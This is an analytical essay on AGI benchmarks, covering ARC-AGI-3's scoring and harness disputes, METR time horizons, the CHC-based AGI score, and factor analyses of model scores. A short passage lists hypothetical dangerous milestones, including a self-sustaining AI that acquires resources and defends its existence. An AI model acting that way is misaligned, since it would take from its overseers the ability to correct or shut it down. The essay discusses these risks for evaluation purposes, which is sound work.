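Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but no one can measure either in a commercial model. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses the number of moves a player needs the first time they play a game. It counts only moves that change the game, not reasoning or internal tool calls, so a model that thinks for an hour before each move can still score 100%. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls this choice "opinionated", but it allows people and machines to be compared on the same measure.

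For each level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of moves the AI made and h is the human baseline, roughly the middle performer among the people who finished the level. At launch the ratio was capped at 1. The revised cap of 1.15 lets a fast level make up for a slow one, although no game can score above 100%.

| AI moves compared with the human baseline | Score if credit were proportional | ARC-AGI-3 score |
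|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 1% |
| 4 times | 25% | 6.25% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 1.25 times | 80% | 64% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |

Squaring makes scores rise slowly at first and then steeply. If each model in a series finishes every level in half as many moves as the one before, and the first needs 16 times as many moves as a person, the scores run 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.25%, 25% and 100%. The proportional improvement in moves is the same at every step, but three quarters of the rise in score comes in the last one. The Foundation chose this rule to separate nearly human performance from much clumsier play. It does that well, but large improvements among weak systems barely show in the scores.

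Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels contribute 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. A total of 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games could come from a model that matched people on the first level of about four games and finished nothing else, or from one that finished the first level of every game with 3.7 times the human number of moves. A reader could not tell from the total alone whether a model had failed at nearly all the games or made a slow start on all of them.

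To save money, the Foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since squaring would leave at most 4% credit for such a level anyway. The effect is mostly negligible in percentage points, but not relative to a score of 0.5%. A model that finished every level with six times the human number of moves would score 2.8% without the limit and zero with it.

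The limit can lower a score much more when a system learns slowly and then plays well. Levels come in order, so a model stopped at the second never reaches the third. Suppose a model matches people on the first level, needs six times their moves on the second because it is working out the rules, and then needs only twice their moves on the last three. It would score 27% without the limit and 6.7% with it. The paper does not report how often models fit this pattern. If they do, the test misses some of the learning it is meant to measure.

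### Claude Opus 4.6 on two measures

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% when the test launched. The Foundation then revised its rules, changing the human baseline from the second-best performer to the middle one, which raised the same model's score to 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% under the revised rules and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

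METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures something quite different. Its researchers collect tasks, most of them in software, and record or estimate how long each takes a person with the relevant expertise. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The figure describes how long the tasks take people, and the model itself may finish them much sooner.

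The time horizon also rests on a theory, that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. This is a rough guide at best. Comforting a grieving friend and multiplying two long numbers by hand might each take ten minutes, but they have little else in common. METR's tasks also need clear instructions and a way to check the result, which much real work lacks. The suite has few long tasks, so estimates for strong models are uncertain. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is not far above the figure for Opus 4.6.

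The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 would hold even with a large error. People who finished a game took a median of 8.1 minutes. With a horizon of 12 hours and β set to 1 for illustration, METR's curve would give Opus 4.6 a 99% chance of completing a task of that length, but it scored almost zero on ARC-AGI-3. The result shows that the time people take is a poor guide to difficulty once the kind of task changes. It does not refute METR's curve, which METR offers for the kinds of task in its suite and not for puzzle games.

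The comparison meets most of the conditions for demonstrating a blind spot. Both organisations tested the same model within a few months, and METR's tasks reuse neither ARC's games nor its scoring. ARC-AGI-3 contains no programming, so it could not have measured this ability. A reader who took 0.50% as a summary of what Opus 4.6 could do would have missed a capability that has great commercial value and also matters for breaking into computer systems.

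But the comparison does not explain why the model did so badly at the games. METR's agents can run commands on a computer, whereas ARC Prize gave Opus 4.6 a prompt of a few sentences and no tools. METR also gives full credit for a finished task however many steps it took, while ARC deducts credit for every extra move. The low score might reflect poor learning, missing tools, the scoring, or some mixture.

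An earlier competition gives another reason not to treat ARC-AGI-3 as a ranking of overall ability. In summer 2025 the Foundation tested entries on three hidden preview games. A small neural network called StochasticGoose won with a respectable 12.58%, although it could not write text. It learned to predict which moves would change the picture and then tried as many of them as it could, which is the kind of search the efficiency rule was meant to discourage. The games differed from those in the final test, so its score is not directly comparable with that of Opus 4.6.

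### From half of one per cent to 100%

Scores stayed flat for a while after the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, lower than its predecessor's score. Opus 4.8 reached about 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and scores rose steeply after that.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
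|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Short prompt, no tools |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

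The scoring rule explains part of this shape. If each model had finished every level using the same multiple of the human number of moves, that multiple would have been 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.8 for Opus 5 and 1.26 for Astra on the standard harness. On that assumption, the rise from 7.78% to 30.16% corresponds to halving the number of moves. Real scores reflect unfinished levels as well as slow ones, so these multiples only illustrate how the scale works. The first score in the table can't be explained by slow play alone, because it would imply 14 times the human number of moves, and the limit would have stopped the model long before that.

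The models improved too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state and plan its moves. This is close to what an intelligent system should do under Chollet's theory.

Many models outside the leading group still score low on the third test. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0% on the first test, 57.5% on the second and 0.42% on the third. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on the second test and 2.82% on the third.

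The competition for outside researchers, ARC Prize 2026, applies much tighter conditions. Entries run offline for nine hours on a single graphics processor, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). ARC Prize has awarded a first milestone prize of $37,500 for open-source work on the games. The contest results show what systems can achieve with limited computing power, so they are not estimates of what the largest models can do.

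### The dispute over harnesses

The Foundation at first refused to use any harness, meaning software built around the model, for its official scores. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built the harness, and it had evidence that the two were easy to confuse. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search and reorganise its record of past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways.

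The paper presents this as the difference between games the harness builders had targeted and games they had not seen. Its own account is less clear, because TR87 is not among the three target games it names. If the Duke team had never seen TR87, their harness transferred to one new game and failed on another, which would be a much less damaging result. In either case, Opus 4.6 went from zero to nearly full marks on TR87 without any change in its weights, so the zero was a poor guide to what it could do with a suitable tool.

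The Foundation also infers that models have no trouble perceiving the grids, since Opus 4.6 could play TR87 through the ordinary interface. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues the opposite, that perception rather than planning determines scores on the test. Success on one game shows that a model can read that game's pictures, but misread pictures may still cause failures in other games. If they do, the score partly measures perception, although the test is meant to measure reasoning.

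The argument became public after Opus 5 took the lead in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's objection that the official harness discarded its model's reasoning after every move. With two settings in OpenAI's API, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material to save space, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. That looks like a fivefold gain on the official 7.8%, and exceeds Opus 5's 30.16%.

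Those comparisons mix different games. According to Agentpedia, a less authoritative site of guides to AI tools, OpenAI ran its test on the public games, whereas the official scores come from the semi-private ones. The public games are easier. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private set. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC's harness, so OpenAI's own settings roughly tripled the score. That is a large effect, but it does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed Opus 5.

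OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on ARC's scale. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, and the Foundation uses a different reference point, but the estimate is plausible. A person who finished every level using 44% more moves than the baseline would score 48%.

In reply to OpenAI, Chollet rejected any harness that a developer had built for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted settings that had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use, provided the tester reported them along with the cost. ARC Prize now describes two official conditions. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long interactions.

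GPT-6 Astra took the test under both, at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

More reasoning helped on the standard harness but made little difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The adapter was also cheaper and faster. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the adapter.

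Constantin's title attributes the result to the harness. That is too strong, since the adapter contains no information about the games and Astra had to work out every rule itself. People who play the games remember their earlier thinking, and a test that discards a model's reasoning between moves handicaps it in a way that has little to do with learning. In this respect, the loss of reasoning resembles an auxiliary factor. The standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapter better measures what Astra can do under realistic conditions, and by that measure the standard score was 37 points too low.

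The same problem probably lowered some of the spring scores, but nobody can say by how much. Weaker models may gain less from keeping their reasoning, or may have failed for other reasons. The high autumn scores, in contrast, may overstate ability. Developers have had the public games since March and could generate thousands of imitations to train on, which the Foundation counts as overfitting. Hidden games make this harder but cannot rule it out, and a score alone does not show whether it happened.

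### What people concluded from scores below 1%

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which released data from 458 human testers, drew the boldest conclusion: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The Foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, the conclusion is sound if the test conditions were fair, because failure at one family of learnable games is enough to refute a claim about every skill. Success at the games would not prove the claim, so the Foundation declined to call Astra AGI when it reached 99.9%.

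Press coverage treated the score as a measure of how far AI still had to go. The Decoder reported the creators' view that scores under 1% showed how far AI systems remained from human adaptability. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the test as an early warning, and cited Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would mean real progress towards AGI. But the test used squared scoring, cut off slow play and ran models in a harness that dropped earlier information, so a score of 0.5% could not support any estimate of the remaining distance. Within six months, a model had closed nearly all of the gap in score.

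None of these statements claimed that the models couldn't do useful work. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which reports that every leading model scored below 1%, also credits reasoning models with the commercial success of coding tools, and expects AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

This supports the obvious defence of ARC, that it was never presented as a measure of every capability. Under this theory, Opus 4.6 could have a 12-hour time horizon and still score 0.50% because it had learned a great deal about software but was poor at learning something new in few attempts. On this view the test worked, and anyone who reads its score as a measure of what the model can do is mistaken.

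The defence succeeds for software ability but is weaker for learning ability, which ARC does claim to measure. The Duke result and the two Astra scores concern games in the benchmark itself, and in both cases a change of conditions revealed performance that the lower score had missed. The Foundation can reply that a harness contributes intelligence of its own. That is a fair objection to software written for particular games, but not to a general setting that lets a model keep its own reasoning.

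The Foundation is also partly responsible for broad readings of the scores. The paper says that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence, but few people will know that "general intelligence" here excludes knowledge, language and any skill a developer has paid for. Someone who looks up Muse Spark Open and finds 0.42% learns only that, under ARC's conditions, the model needs far too many moves to finish unfamiliar games or never finishes them.

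## AGI scores built on lists of human abilities

The ARC tests are based on a definition of intelligence. Other researchers start from a list of the mental abilities that psychologists have found in people, test an AI system on each one and combine the results. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used such a list in *A Definition of AGI* to score OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% would mean artificial general intelligence. Their list covers far more than ARC, whose puzzles they relate to skills worth five of the 100 points. But GPT-5 had already reached the maximum score in mathematics, the list has no entry for programming, and a decision about what counts as memory may have lowered the model's score by ten points.

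### How psychologists drew up the list

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for the theory comes mainly from factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to the same people, measure how strongly scores on each pair of tests correlate, and look for a smaller number of unobserved factors that could explain those correlations.

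Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, picture puzzles and number series. In this invented example, the two knowledge tests correlate at 0.64, the two puzzle tests at 0.49, and each knowledge test with each puzzle test at 0.34. If a single factor lay behind all four, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings, meaning how strongly each test correlates with the factor:

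r_ij = λ_i × λ_j

Loadings on a single factor of 0.8 for the knowledge tests and 0.7 for the puzzles reproduce the first two figures, but they predict 0.56 for the mixed pairs, well above 0.34. Separate factors for knowledge and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.6 between them, fit better (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 is about 0.34). A more general factor above both can then explain the 0.6 correlation.

Cattell made a similar distinction between fluid reasoning and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills people gain through learning. Fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, which is further evidence that the two differ. The theory's three levels come from Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, which later psychologists combined with the work of Cattell and Horn. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues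 (2026) describe working memory, processing speed, and long-term storage and retrieval as further broad abilities in the current theory, related to but distinct from fluid reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider CHC the best-validated model of human intelligence, though they also point readers to published criticism of it. Almost all the major clinical IQ tests now follow CHC, but all of the support for it comes from testing people. An adult who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, but an AI system may do one without the other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single dimension captures 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, but this does not establish that models share the human factors.

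### Ten domains worth 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt the CHC abilities into ten domains, leaving out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. In people, fluid reasoning predicts results on many other tests, but they doubt that this must hold for AI, so each domain counts for 10% of the total.

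| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems that habit and knowledge alone cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
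| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
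| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided into smaller skills that are scored separately. GPT-5 got seven points for on-the-spot reasoning, made up of two for deduction, two of a possible four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, and one for planning. It got no points for adaptation, which evaluators measure with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

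The framework specifies tasks rather than relying on a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions. This makes the scores somewhat less precise, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different scores.

### Full marks in mathematics

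GPT-5 received all ten points for mathematics in 2025. A score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, earns full credit in arithmetic, provided the model has not memorised the answers. The hardest material in the domain includes competition algebra, undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, is far harder. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as the technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, but a grader applying their AGI framework would give Astra the same ten points for mathematics as GPT-5, because ten is the maximum.

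The knowledge tests have even lower ceilings. A model earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in any two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American high school students take. A model that already knows physics and chemistry gains no points by learning biology or becoming an expert on viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues set this limit on purpose, because they want to test whether a system has a reasonable knowledge of science, not whether it knows every subject.

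A model can also improve without gaining points, even when its score is below the maximum. On each of two versions of Raven's matrices, a well-known test of finding patterns, a model gets no points if it does worse than the average person, one point if it is between average and the 90th percentile, and two points from the 90th percentile up, so rising from the 51st percentile to the 89th adds nothing. In visual perception, a model gets two points for mastering one of five tasks and four for mastering all five, so mastering a second, third or fourth task adds no points.

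A ceiling makes sense because the score concerns the breadth of a well-educated adult, and without a limit, superhuman mathematics could make up for an inability to see or remember. Evaluators can keep the ceiling and still avoid most of the loss of information by publishing the underlying test results next to the points.

### Abilities without points

The list of narrow abilities does not include programming, although millions of people can program. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure cognitive abilities rather than specialised, economically valuable know-how. The software work that gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 12-hour time horizon would therefore earn no points of its own, and would affect the score only if it drew on skills on the list, such as planning.

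Persuasion has no entry either. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the framework spreads social skills over several domains, with understanding how people feel under common sense, reading faces under vision, and inferring beliefs under reasoning. These skills help with persuasion, but a system that understands what someone believes may not be able to change that belief, and the tests cover only the understanding.

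Abilities that people lack are harder to include because there are no human tests to adapt. For example, psychologists have never had a reason to test whether someone can divide a job among hundreds of copies of themselves and merge the work without confusion. If an AI system could do this, it might earn points for each copy's reading and planning, but not for coordinating the copies.

The framework makes one exception by giving three points for producing images and short videos, although people can only picture simple scenes in their heads and usually need tools to show anything complicated. Hendrycks and colleagues include this skill because they consider it an important part of general intelligence in the modern era. A list drawn from human psychology can therefore include a partly non-human ability, but only after someone notices it and decides it deserves points.

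### Long-term memory and its substitutes

To test long-term storage, an evaluator gives the system new information, such as the names and hobbies of several fictional people, and asks about it after 48 hours' worth of other experience. In a longer test, the evaluator teaches the system a procedure for cleaning data and, after a week's worth of experience, asks it to clean a suitable dataset. The evaluator must ask the questions in a new session, with external tools switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in all three parts of this domain.

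Developers work around models' lack of lasting memory in two main ways. They put a long history into the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, or let the model search a store of documents for relevant passages. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", in which a model's strength compensates for a weakness. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task accumulates material over days or weeks. Document search retrieves facts, but they do not consider it a substitute for a memory that keeps updating with experience. They suggest that adding a module that continually adjusts the model's weights might solve the problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes models as relying on these methods "to fake persistence".

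On the opposite reading, notes and searches are another way to exercise the same ability. A system that writes a procedure in a file one Monday and follows it correctly the next Monday has kept the information for a week. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which presents a framework they developed at Google DeepMind. They note that "short-term" and "long-term" memory describe mechanisms in the human brain, which may not be relevant to AI. They would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, and would test the whole system along with its built-in tools.

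They also warn that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its searching instead of its memory. Burnell and colleagues let the designer of each test choose the tools, but insist that the people in the comparison group have the same ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues allow search only for questions about current affairs, such as who is president. This is sensible, since nobody can know last week's news without having seen or heard it. But the exception implies that looking something up can be part of an ability, which weakens the case for excluding search everywhere else.

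Evaluators could settle much of the dispute by running the storage tests with and without the system's notes, and by including tasks in which nobody reminds the system to consult them. In one suitable task already in the framework, a user asks for a particular sign-off on emails, and the evaluator checks a week later whether the system still uses it unprompted. If a system passes with its notes, it has the capability, even though its weights never changed. If it fails because it does not consult the notes when it should, or cannot find what it needs in them, Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the substitute is brittle.

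Whether a grader accepts substitutes can change the total substantially. Full credit for storage would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 67%. The model also lost four points for inventing facts when it had no search tool, so a grader who accepted both substitutes and found that they worked could give it 71%.

### One number from ten scores

As percentages of the points available, GPT-5's ten results are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. An evaluator can combine them in several ways:

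- Arithmetic mean: (90 + 100 + … + 30) / 10 = 57%
- Minimum: 0%
- Geometric mean: (90 × 100 × … × 30)^(1/10) = 0%

The arithmetic mean lets a strength in one domain offset a weakness in another. Reynolds objects that a system scoring 90% for speed and zero for memory storage still gets nine points from those two domains, and doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. With the minimum or the geometric mean, a zero in any domain makes the overall score zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0% on either measure, which hides the progress between them.

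These stricter measures also depend heavily on the disputed decision about memory. The table shows how GPT-5's total changes when a grader changes only the credit for long-term storage.

| Points for long-term storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 10 of 10 | 67% | 61% | 30% |

If a grader gives the model's notes a single point, the arithmetic mean rises by one percentage point and the geometric mean rises by 49.

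Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean:

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. The starting score for GPT-5 is 58% rather than 57%.

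A zero score would reduce many of these means to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. The result depends on the number chosen, and nothing in GPT-5's behaviour determines which number is right. With the row of scores above, replacing a zero with one thousandth of full marks gives 31%, one millionth gives 15% and one billionth gives 8%.

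Fourati's main argument is that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare intelligence to an engine whose worst component limits its power, warn that a total score can hide a critical failure, and recommend publishing all ten results. But GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, which contradicts the strict version of the argument, that the weakest ability always holds back all the others. The lack of memory storage limits tasks that need it but may not affect others.

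Fourati supports the 24% figure with results from a separate benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because percentages from unrelated scales can agree by chance, and a puzzle test of abstract reasoning cannot confirm a measure that also covers hearing, vision and speed.

Fourati's coherence measure makes strengths harder to see. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storage would score 90% by the arithmetic mean but about 38% by the coherence measure. The lower figure may be fair as a measure of how general the system is, but someone who wants to know what it can do would learn more from the ten separate results. No formula for combining those results can recover an ability the list doesn't score.

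### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In a framework published in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues report a profile of abilities instead of a total score. They criticise earlier efforts, including Chollet's and the AGI score, for covering too little of human cognition and comparing systems with people too loosely. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

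The list draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments as well as tests of ability. Unlike the AGI score, it gives a system credit for understanding and writing computer code and for taking in text directly, which people cannot do because they must see, hear or touch the words. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score but is not one of the ten faculties here, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would still measure speed across all ten.

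They propose a protocol with three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Evaluators use many tasks aimed at each faculty. They keep the tasks private, let an independent party audit them, and vary the difficulty and format so that one awkward format does not distort the result.
2. **Test people.** A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer formats and tools.
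3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

The second stage guards against the unequal comparisons that Millière and Rathkopf described. The third stage brings back a ceiling, because a system slightly better than everyone in the sample and one vastly better would both outperform 100% of people. A reader would need the raw scores to tell them apart.

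The paper illustrates these profiles with three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find that the existing benchmarks for profiling real systems have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are building private tests with academic researchers to fill these gaps.

They think AI systems will probably have cognitive processes that people lack, and they are certain that systems will develop capabilities that do not fit neatly into their list of ten human faculties. As existing examples, they mention lidar, which senses distance with laser light, and the direct generation of images. They leave the question of how to identify and include such capabilities to later versions.

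For this reason among others, they do not want anyone to rely on cognitive tests alone. They call it "absolutely critical" to test a system end to end on its intended work before deploying it. If the system fails, its profile may help explain why. They also acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. An evaluator could reasonably expect a system with a low planning score to struggle with long projects, but would have to try it on some before concluding that it does.

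### Dangerous abilities as separate milestones

Hendrycks and colleagues have a direct reply to the complaint that their score misses valuable or dangerous capabilities: they designed it to define human-level AI, and they do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation or economic change. They name several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including:

- **Pandemic AI**, which could design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
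- **Cyberwarfare AI**, which could plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids.
- **Self-sustaining AI**, which could operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI**, which could do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI, without human help.

This answers the objection that the score is wrong, but it also means nobody can use the 57% score to judge how close any of these milestones is. A model could become much better at breaking into computer networks without raising its score. The domains where it scores poorly may still matter, since an attack lasting several weeks might need lasting memory. But if notes in a file are enough for the attacker's system, a zero for memory storage would be falsely reassuring.

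The label "AGI" makes such a misreading more likely, because people attach large consequences to it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the definition can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human ability tests or learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI had replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge, but the families of definitions measure different things. A government that waited for a high CHC-based score before regulating dangerous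 systems would be waiting partly for human-style memory, which a system may not need to be dangerous.

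## Checking whether scores behave as the theory says

If language models have the separate abilities that the theory lists for humans, such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, then a model that does well on one reasoning test should usually do well on others, and less reliably on tests of knowledge. An evaluator can check this with a table of scores from many models. Most researchers who have tried it find one strong general factor and have trouble finding the human abilities underneath. A strong general factor makes it less likely that a model with mediocre scores excels at something nobody tested, but how much less likely depends on assumptions that evaluators can't confirm from the scores.

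### From a table of scores to a general factor

Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. With one general factor, the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j is

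z_ij = λ_j · G_i + u_ij

where G_i is the model's position on the general factor, λ_j is the benchmark's loading, and u_ij is whatever is left over. The software looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations.

Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the general factor. Squaring the loadings gives the share of each benchmark's variance that the factor explains: 81%, 64% and 49%. Researchers usually report the average, which here is 65%. The rest of each benchmark's variance comes from chance and from anything that only that benchmark measures, and the correlations can't separate the two. If two benchmarks correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings, they share something besides the general factor.

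Some researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. It makes no allowance for chance, so its percentages tend to be higher. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

When five benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance in their scores. It would explain 20% even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The percentage mostly restates the average correlation, so it does not show that a single cause lies behind the scores. Towns with good libraries often have good swimming pools and roads too, because rich towns can pay for all three, but a town can still build a good library and neglect its roads.

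### What the theories predict

CHC theory predicts that scores on all the tests will correlate positively, and that tests of the same broad ability will correlate more strongly than tests of different ones. Chollet's theory distinguishes learning efficiency from accumulated skill, so scores on tests with unfamiliar problems should correlate with one another but may not correlate with scores on tests of knowledge.

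When the scores don't fit the theory, the theory may be wrong about language models. It's also possible that the benchmark lists a test under the wrong ability, that an awkward answer format distorted the scores, or that the models tested were too few or too similar. The scores alone are rarely enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Looking for human abilities in language models

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The factors were only moderately correlated (0.22 to 0.51). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so training can apparently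 raise one ability while lowering another.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The data had almost as many tasks as models, and the three-factor solution fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. But the language-modelling factor is still useful because it matches no ability in the CHC list. It appeared because the data happened to include four tasks that measured it. It may also partly reflect a shared scoring method, since most of these tasks are scored on the probabilities a model gives to a text rather than on its answers to questions.

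A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), tested CHC directly. It started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. It assigned 12 tests to four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests taken by people. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

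When Ilić and Gignac fitted the structure that CHC predicts, the four abilities did not appear. The estimated variances for two of them were negative, and a variance cannot be negative. The only narrower factor they found combined knowledge with reading.

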